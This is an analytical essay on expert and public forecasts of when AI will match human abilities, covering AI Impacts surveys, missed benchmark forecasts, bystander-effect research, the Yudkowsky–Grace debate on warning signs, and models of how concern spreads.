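Over eight years, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years earlier. It barely changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved twelve years earlier in just over a year, between a survey taken before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and one taken after.

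Some of that jump may come from a change in who answered. Each survey drew a new sample, and in 2023 AI Impacts widened its mailing list from researchers who had published at two conferences to those who had published in six conferences and journals. But the date moved another five years by December 2024, when the survey used the same six, so opinion in the field probably did shift.

Few of the people invited took part. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the latest survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. The results could be skewed if people who already fear AI are keener to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future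 of AI progress", not risk. That year, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the forecast date might have been earlier if everyone had replied.

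A more serious gap is that the surveys probably include too few staff from the leading AI companies, who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

Researchers also took the possibility of an early arrival more seriously than the dates suggest. In 2023 the group's combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose to 10% in the 2024 survey. Yet in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. There is a similar gap between worry and salience among the public.

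### Every task, or all occupations

The two dates in each row of the table contradict each other. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but in every survey it is at least 50 years later.

In the first survey, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned some researchers to answer about tasks and others about occupations. The first group's combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do "every task" within 44 years, while the second group's was a 50% chance that they could do all occupations within 121. (AI Impacts has since given the first figure as 45 years, or 2061.) Since the groups differed only by chance, the gap must come from the wording of the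 questions or their context. Before asking about all occupations, the survey asked about particular jobs, ending with one that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded respondents of the obstacles to automation.

The gap has since fallen from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. According to Portfolio, the researchers still don't know why it is so large, though the different definitions and wording may explain some of it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, takes the 2023 answers literally and asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people for several generations without replacing them. They probably don't, and have probably never compared the two dates. Yudkowsky, writing about the first survey, concluded that people give such answers when they have to produce an estimate they can't make.

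The trend is a little more trustworthy than the dates because AI Impacts has kept the wording of its survey questions nearly identical. But between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for tasks moved two years earlier while the forecast for occupations moved about 27 years later, so it is hard to say that researchers had changed their minds in either direction. The two forecasts did not move in the same direction until after 2022.

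### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Forecasts of how AI will do on particular tests can be checked much sooner, and some of the best known greatly underestimated progress.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best program then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and about 52% by the middle of 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International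 Mathematical Olympiad. The experts typically expected it in 2030, and the tournament forecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

AI Impacts reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could download a language model and train it further without help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 some staff at leading AI companies were delegating all their coding to AI systems, and the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. That milestone has almost certainly arrived early too. An early arrival isn't necessarily a forecasting mistake, since about half of all events should happen before the date by which a good forecaster gave them even odds, but it becomes a problem when nearly all of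 them do.

Other forecasts expected progress too soon, or proved correct. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. More recently, Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. One was that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% in mid-2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but only by a few months.

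Expectations move later as well as earlier. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway progress, moved his estimate back to around 2030. A year later he had brought it forward again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

### Peak knowledge and average knowledge

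In a 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky explained why most experts in a field would be late to see a new technology coming. It arrives when the people who know most about it can make it work, but other experts judge how far off it is by how hard it looks with the tools and ideas they have. If fifty laboratories are working on a problem and only one has found the method, the date of arrival depends on that one, but a survey of all fifty will mostly collect the views of the 49 that can't see how to do it. Even the leaders may see it only shortly beforehand, as Enrico Fermi did with the nuclear chain reaction.

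People who don't know how to build a technology may say it is fifty years away whether it is two years away or sixty. If Yudkowsky is right, their confidence that AGI is distant is weak evidence about when it will arrive, and so is their confidence that it is near. His argument therefore doesn't imply that AGI is close.

The surveys come close to testing whether secrecy kept researchers from seeing the advances coming. When AI Impacts collected its answers in the summer of 2022, OpenAI was finishing the training of GPT-4, which hardly anyone outside the company had seen. The wider field's forecast for AI that could do every task was 2059. By October 2023, when researchers had used GPT-4 themselves, the forecast was 2047. A few people had information in 2022 that probably would have changed many others' forecasts, though this doesn't show that 2059 was wrong, since GPT-4 was nowhere near able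 to do every task. Secrecy was also not the only reason researchers were slow to revise their forecasts. ChatGPT affected their views even though they had been able to read about its forerunner, GPT-3, since 2020.

People near the leading companies also expect faster progress than other experts do, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. According to Portfolio, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is for much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two forecasts. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to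 build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and Clark had nine more months of evidence, so they are only a rough measure of how far apart the two camps are.

In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) recounts that an AI company employee at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in October 2026, compared the moment to December 2019, when a strange illness was spreading somewhere else and few people knew what to make of it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% after a colleague resigned in alarm (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The median researcher in the 2024 survey gave about the same figure for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but without a time limit.

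Insiders may still be wrong. AI companies attract people who already believe in AGI, and their leaders benefit when investors believe in it too. Many of the most alarmed forecasters know one another well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Simon is a difficult case for Yudkowsky, because few people knew more about AI in 1965, and he was wildly optimistic. Experts in a technology are better placed to notice that it is about to work, but their knowledge may also lead them to underestimate the remaining problems.

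Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because much of the evidence is private. In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it said the evidence could help competitors. As Mother Jones explains, hardly anyone else can therefore judge how convincing it was. The average researcher has to decide how far to trust people who may know more.

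### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so.

In interviews that spring, Hinton gave two reasons. The first was that large language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was that thousands of copies of a model can share what each has learned almost at once, while people have to teach each other slowly.

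Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might be a few years or decades away. He has since said that he read warnings about the dangers of AI before ChatGPT and ignored them.

Hinton and Bengio could have learned of the argument without any milestone, since Good had published his in 1965. They seem to have been moved by seeing systems do things that they had expected to take much longer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that experts will give early warning, because the two understood neural networks about as well as anyone alive.

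The same evidence did not persuade Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He continued to argue that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Fisher and Severini think that such disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history and technological change. They note that Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and part of his own concern to being "mildly depressed". Temperament may well help explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree, but it is a poor explanation for how quickly Hinton's timeline changed.

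### Experts and the public in 2025 and 2026

In recent surveys that asked experts and the public the same questions, the public no longer tends to expect faster progress than experts do. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%.

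The public may not have become more sceptical, since many of the 2018 answers were probably guesses. Questions about working hours are easier to answer thoughtfully, because anyone with a job can consider what AI does in that job now.

Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The public tends to expect less from AI than experts do and is also much less pleased about it, and raising its expectations to match those of experts would not necessarily make it as hopeful.

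Experts also disagree with one another, so the public has no single expert view to adopt. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an early October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22% said that AGI already existed and 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but LEAP's larger panel was also split. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

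The widest differences appear when the "experts" work at an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, surveyed American adults and Anthropic's own staff. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

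Experience may account for some of this. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff, many of whom presumably write code, which AI does well. But many Americans expect AI to win the equivalent of a Nobel prize within four years, while hardly any expect it to do most of their own job. AI researchers similarly expected machines to be able to do every task long before all occupations were automated. Among both Americans and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link to be about equally strong in the two groups.

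## Why do people react so little to ambiguous signs?

Bengio read warnings about AI for years before he acted on one. People often see a sign of danger and do nothing, especially when those around them are also doing nothing. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, and both sides of the main debate about AI warnings start from the same experiment.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published a study of how people respond to a possible emergency. They invited Columbia University students, supposedly to discuss city life, and asked them to fill in forms in a waiting room first, as Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* recounts. While the students wrote, the experimenters let white smoke into the room through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others each sat with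 two actors who had instructions to ignore the smoke.

Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. One of the ten who sat with actors reported it, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three. The other five groups did nothing, even after smoke had filled the room.

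Students who were alone failed to report it a quarter of the time. If being in a group made no difference, the chance that three students would all fail to report it would be ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or about 2%, so at least one person should have reported it in about 98% of the groups. Someone did in only 38%. The samples were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, quotes their explanations in an essay on fire alarms (Grace, 2021). Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" that would make them fill in the forms honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

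The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides a worry and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. When three students see the smoke, each is unsure what it is and glances at the other two while trying to look unconcerned. Each sees two calm faces and concludes that there is no fire. Similarly, when a lecturer asks a confused class whether there are any questions, no one raises a hand, and each student concludes that the rest have understood.

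Stronger evidence would probably have moved the students if the calm faces had convinced them that the smoke was harmless, but it might not have if they suspected a fire and didn't want to look foolish. Yudkowsky favours embarrassment as the main explanation. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that the calm faces misled the students, which fits what the students said, although people don't always know or admit why they did something.

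People may also leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In another experiment from 1968, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, where they heard an actor pretend to have a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. The students couldn't see one another, so calm faces can't explain the difference. Someone who expects AGI soon may likewise assume that governments and researchers are dealing with it.

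### Replications

Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested the same idea with a fire alarm instead of smoke. Their participants were 150 people, half in a laboratory and half in a virtual-reality copy of it. The alarm went off ten minutes into a dull picture-matching task. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 walked to the exit, compared with 9 of the 50 beside someone who ignored the alarm and 38 of the 50 beside someone who left. These totals combine the real and virtual rooms. The person who ignored the alarm had less effect in virtual reality, where most participants guessed that the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room.

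Participants also rated how much danger they had felt. The ratings did not differ reliably between those who had been alone and those who had company, and they did not help predict who left. The passive neighbour seems to have kept people in the room without making them feel much safer, which is some evidence that they stayed out of embarrassment or conformity rather than because they misread the situation.

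The effect is usually smaller than the smoke experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people would help when alone, roughly 35% would help with others present. The reduction was smaller when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to be passive, so the 10% in the smoke experiment is probably an extreme case.

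Company also had less effect when people saw the situation as dangerous. In an experiment that The Psychologist describes, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. Company made a big difference only when people could doubt that the woman was in serious danger. With transformative AI there is nearly always room for doubt, since nobody has seen it yet.

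People conform even when they have nothing to fear. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several actors have given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the actors' wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when correct answers earned them money. When the researchers used political statements instead of lines, the conformity rate was 38%. A view about AGI is more like a political opinion than a judgment of length, so people probably conform about AGI at least as readily as they do about lines.

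### Yudkowsky's case that no alarm will come

Yudkowsky based his 2017 essay on the smoke experiment. He reasons that if people stayed seated because they doubted there was a fire, an alarm would be even less likely than smoke to make them leave, because it is weaker evidence of fire. He concludes that they stay because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm removes this fear.

Yudkowsky argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute. When a program does something impressive, it may have come closer to general intelligence, or the task may have needed less intelligence than people thought. Some people once expected that a machine would need something close to AGI to beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did so in 1997 with methods of little use outside chess. AlphaGo's methods were more general, and Yudkowsky took its victory seriously, but anyone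 could still say that Go had turned out to be easy. We would need to watch many civilisations develop AI to know that a Go victory comes about ten years before AGI, and we can observe only our own.

He also does not expect experts to settle the matter. By his account, leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, their own work stopped feeling difficult, and an AI's intelligence struck them as magical. He thinks these conditions will be met only when AGI is almost here or has already arrived. He concludes that no earlier event will create common knowledge that it is time to act, so people who wait for one will wait until it is too late to help much.

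Many people would say they are too uncertain to act. Yudkowsky suggests a test. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, everyone else thinks so too, and everyone agrees on what people should do at those odds. If you would then feel comfortable doing it, uncertainty about AGI isn't what is stopping you now.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because other people's agreement is evidence, and a sensible person would be more confident of the 50% estimate if everyone shared it. Some actions also work only if others join in. A company that pauses its research on its own may lose its lead and achieve nothing else, so its managers could reasonably wait for agreement even if they felt no embarrassment.

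### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that fear of judgment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In 1979 a fire in a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert whom Grace quotes says diners could smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure how well supported this explanation of the deaths is, but experiments also suggest that an alarm may not be enough to make people leave. Nearly half of the participants who were alone in Kinateder and Warren's experiment ignored the alarm, and *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites studies in a cinema where people stayed because others did.

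She suspects that alarms mostly work by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and, in schools and dormitories, signaling that an authority wants people out. In one filmed test, people stayed in their seats while the alarm rang, then left promptly when someone in a safety vest told them to. An alarm also gives a nervous person an excuse to leave, because "the alarm is ringing" sounds less fearful than "I think I smell smoke".

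These effects depend on rules that someone wrote long before the fire, when caution wasn't embarrassing. Grace suggests doing the same for AI, with researchers choosing measurable thresholds in advance and respected institutions agreeing on what to do when a system crosses one. Yudkowsky thinks people can't agree on what the evidence means at the moment of danger, and this plan wouldn't require them to. But they would have to agree on the thresholds beforehand, and a company that disliked the result could still dispute the measurement.

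Grace thinks concern usually grows without any alarm. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing, so whoever speaks first takes most of the social risk. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, one person's departure raised the number who left from 26 in 50 to 38 in 50. Among millions of people, this effect can become a cascade. Grace also points to worries about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, which seem to have spread from a few concerned scientists without a single decisive alarm.

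Yudkowsky concludes from the lack of an alarm that people should act now, despite feeling uncertain. Grace replies that the lack of an alarm can't itself be a reason to act, because imaginary dangers don't set off alarms either. She thinks people should judge the evidence and then correct for their likely bias towards inaction. She also suspects that by the time society coordinates a response to AI, it will be too late.

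### What ChatGPT and 2026 imply

Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on the signs. Hinton and LeCun looked at the same language models and drew opposite conclusions. Even after the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, some AI researchers in a small poll said that AGI already existed, while others said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Their answers would not differ so much if everyone had recognized a clear signal.

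His predictions about how people would talk were less accurate. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles dismissing fears of extinction until the end, but the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement of May 2023. He also listed "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation" as a sign that would come only with AGI. ChatGPT could hold a sensible conversation in 2022, when few people thought it was an AGI, and its successor helped change Hinton's mind.

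Yudkowsky could answer that AGI is near. He allowed in his essay that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI and that even sober people might then shorten their timelines. The events since 2022 will fit his account fairly well if AGI arrives in the next few years, but if it takes another thirty, he will have been wrong to expect so little change until the last moment.

The record so far fits Grace's account more easily. Concern rose in steps when well-known people spoke up and gave others something to cite. Grace wrote in 2021 that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgment. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement were warnings of this kind. But speaking out is easier than acting, and very few AI researchers named existential risk as their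 main concern when surveyed.

### Growth that looks slow at first

Embarrassment can hold people back only if they have noticed something worrying. Many may not notice, because they misjudge how fast AI is improving. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a quantity that multiplied by about the same factor at each step and asked them to estimate a later value. Often, two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. They did no better when the researchers first explained how exponential growth works.

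Suppose the best AI system can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the length to keep growing by one hour every four months will soon greatly underestimate what the best system can do.

| Months from the start | Doubling every four months | Straight line through the first doubling |
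|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After eight months the two forecasts differ by only an hour, which is easy to attribute to a test that overstates the machine's ability. After two years, the machine can do more than a week and a half of full-time work under the faster forecast, but not quite a day's under the slower one. About half of the increase in the faster forecast comes in the last four months, so a person who waits for dramatic progress before paying attention will have little time left to respond.

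Exponential growth stops eventually, and the curve looks much the same until it does. People who habitually assume steady growth will miss explosive growth when it happens, but they will also avoid mistakes like Henry Adams's forecast based on coal. With AI, assuming steady growth has led to poor predictions so far, at least on tests such as MATH, where even paid forecasters expected far too little progress.

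### "Not really AI"

People can also notice an achievement and decide that it doesn't count as AI. AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, nobody calls it AI any more. Most Americans in 2018 didn't know that Google Translate used AI, though it would have seemed very intelligent two generations earlier. If people stop counting each success as AI, only the things machines can't do are left in the category, and AI seems to make no progress.

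Yudkowsky thinks people are partly justified in deciding, once a machine can do a task, that it takes less intelligence than they had thought. Until then, they can only guess how much it takes. The impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, such as chess, so part of each surprise comes from learning that the task was easier than it seemed.

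The excuse that a task was easier than it looked gets weaker when the same system succeeds at many unrelated tasks. Chess may have been easier than it looked, but it is harder to believe that translation, programming, essay writing and school mathematics all were too, and that a single language model happened to be good at each of them. Sceptics can avoid fooling themselves by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Few people do this, and the many definitions of AGI make it easy to switch to a stricter one after a machine has met the first.

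### Judging by weaker models

Most people form their view of AI from whatever version they have tried, which is often an old one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March 2023. Free users generally had an older model until May 2024. A student who tried the free version in April 2024 and found it unimpressive was judging a system that OpenAI had surpassed about twenty months earlier.

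At the pace in the table, twenty months is five doublings, so when the student's model can manage one-hour tasks, the staff's can manage 32-hour tasks. Real progress in those years may well have been slower, but the gap would still have been large. The gap is larger still for people who rely on old impressions. A person who caught a chatbot inventing a book title in 2023 may still be telling the story in 2026, long after that model became obsolete.

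The size of this effect on public opinion is unknown. Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI than the American public does, and they have better access to it, but they also chose to work at an AI company and do different jobs. A fair test would randomly give people either a free model or the best one available, then compare their expectations after a few months. Using a better model might not raise expectations. Over 2023, the Dutch panel came to expect ChatGPT to change society less, even as more members heard of it, and familiarity may make any tool seem ordinary.

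### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

As Grace points out, there was no fire in the smoke-filled room, so the groups that stayed in their seats were correct, and in general three people's impressions are better evidence than one person's. Embarrassment may even be useful if it restrains people who would otherwise panic over nothing.

The public has heard many false alarms about AI. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any job by 1985, which did not happen. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better than they did within about five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. People who ignored these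 claims lost nothing. AI companies also profit when people believe that their products are about to change the world, which is another reason to discount what they say.

How much people should discount a new claim depends on how often similar claims have failed. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough figure: if a kind of claim has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the chance that the next one is true is 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 failed announcements that human-level AI was close, the next would have a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%. A response would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than 4.5% of the harm it would prevent if the claim were true. If that harm were a catastrophe, some safety research or a contingency plan would easily pass this test, but shutting down an entire industry might not. So a long run of false alarms can justify keeping the response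 small, but it rarely justifies doing nothing.

Laplace's rule also gives every claim equal weight, though some have much better evidence. Simon based his prediction on programs that could prove simple theorems and solve puzzles. People who made similar claims in 2026 could point to systems that did research tasks lasting hours or days. The sceptics' good record is also less reassuring than it seems. Someone who had said every year since 1958 that human-level AI was more than ten years away would have been right for decades, but would say it just as confidently in the last ten years before it arrived, when the claim was false.

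## How can awareness rise suddenly, and why does it fade?

Decades of false alarms have given people reason to discount new claims about AI, but they sometimes change their minds quickly. A single surprise can justify a large change in one person's beliefs. Across a society, a few people becoming slightly more willing to speak or act can lead many others to do the same. Attention then tends to fall, often long before anyone has solved the problem.

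### One person's belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Then an AI system runs a profitable company for a year without human help. Anna thinks this milestone was 60% likely if transformative AI is that close, and 20% likely if it isn't.

Out of 100 possible worlds that fit what Anna knew beforehand, transformative AI is close in 10, and the milestone happens in 6 of those. The milestone also happens in 18 of the 90 worlds where transformative AI isn't close. Anna now knows she is in one of the 24 worlds where the milestone happened. Transformative AI is close in 6 of those 24, so her belief that it is close should rise from 10% to 25%.

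Ben also starts at 10%, but he expected the milestone either way. He thought it 90% likely if transformative AI is close and 80% likely if it isn't. Out of 100 worlds, it therefore happens in 9 of the 10 where transformative AI is close and 72 of the 90 where it isn't. The same news raises his estimate only to 9 out of 81, or about 11%.

An event can raise a person's belief to at most its old value divided by the probability they had given the event. Ben gave the milestone an 81% chance overall, so his estimate could rise from 10% to at most 10% divided by 81%, or about 12%. A big change of mind therefore requires a surprise, but being surprised isn't always a good reason to change one's mind. If Anna had thought the milestone 2% likely whether or not transformative AI was close, it would have surprised her greatly but given her no reason to change her estimate.

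If the milestone had not happened, Anna and Ben should both have lowered their estimates to about 5%. People who raise their estimate at each milestone should also lower it when an expected one doesn't happen. Many probably forget to, because the news rarely covers a milestone that didn't happen.

Anna thought the milestone was three times as likely if transformative AI was close. Two more milestones with the same ratio would raise her estimate from 25% to 50% and then to 75%, provided each was new evidence and not the same advance in another form. If she would change careers only at 50%, she would do nothing after the first milestone and change after the second, even though both were equally strong evidence.

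Hinton changed his mind much as Anna did, after GPT-4 turned out to know far more than he had expected. Most of the public may have been more like Ben, but for a different reason. They may not have known that conversation is hard for a computer, and so had no reason to be surprised when a computer managed it.

### A hundred people in a square

Anna may become convinced and still keep quiet until other people speak up. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account of such situations. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, a rioter is less likely to be arrested as the crowd grows. Similarly, a scientist who says publicly that AI could kill everyone probably risks less ridicule as more colleagues say so.

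Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join in. But if the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first person and the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

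To find where a crowd will stop growing, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, a share F(r) will have joined at the next step, so the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered square, one person has joined and only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot ends there.

Sudden jumps can also happen in less carefully arranged crowds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close to the average, hardly anyone is willing to start, and no more than about six people join. As the spread widens, the number who join rises slowly until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. The table applies his rule to a crowd on either side of that point.

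| Step | People who have joined, standard deviation 12 | People who have joined, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

The two crowds would look identical in any survey of average attitudes. Even someone who watched the first five steps would see only a handful of people in each.

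A milestone can start a cascade by lowering people's thresholds, but the effect depends on whose thresholds it lowers. In the square where the riot stopped at one person, lowering a single threshold from 2 to 1 would bring everyone into the riot, while lowering another person's from 60 to 50 would change nothing. The size of the public reaction is therefore poor evidence of how large the milestone was.

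Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In about 37% of these crowds, nobody will be willing to start a riot. In another 14%, one person will start and nobody will be willing to join them. At most one person therefore riots in just over half of the crowds, even though the city's opinions never change. Friendships can also stop a cascade. When a colleague of Granovetter's simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the original square of 100 rioters usually ended up with one.

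### Hidden opinions

Everyone in the square can see how many others have joined, but political opinions are harder to see because people lie about them. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means misstating one's beliefs in public because of what others may think. It differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which the calm of others may mislead people, because here people know what they think and conceal it.

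People who oppose a government dislike hiding their opinion, but speaking out is dangerous. The danger falls as the opposition appears to grow, so each person has a point at which speaking out becomes the better choice. A trivial event can make the opposition look slightly bigger, which is enough for a few people to speak out. The opposition then looks bigger still, and a government that seemed unshakeable may lose its support within weeks.

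Outsiders can't easily predict this, since they see only what people say in public. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, and according to Kuran it surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing it from exile. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran added that a few weeks before the February 1917 revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. After a revolution, people voice grievances they had kept to themselves, and the revolution looks inevitable.

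*Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car in the Soviet Union*, a summary of Kuran's work on Eastern Europe, notes that people who join a growing movement late will later portray themselves as long-standing members. Pollsters should therefore not rely on asking people afterwards when they began to worry about AI.

Kuran's theory probably applies only weakly to the general public's view of AI. Americans can tell an anonymous pollster that they are worried without risking punishment, and in Monmouth's 2023 poll more than half did. There was not much hidden worry for a milestone to bring into the open, although many of the worried may not have known how many others agreed with them.

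People whose careers depend on AI have more reason to hide their views. An engineer may fear what her employer is building, and a professor may worry that his colleagues will think him a crank. People can also hide doubts that advanced AI is near or dangerous. A company founder who privately thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to tell investors, and a researcher at an organisation devoted to AI risk may keep quiet about thinking the risk is small. If all these people spoke freely, the balance of public statements could move towards alarm or away from it.

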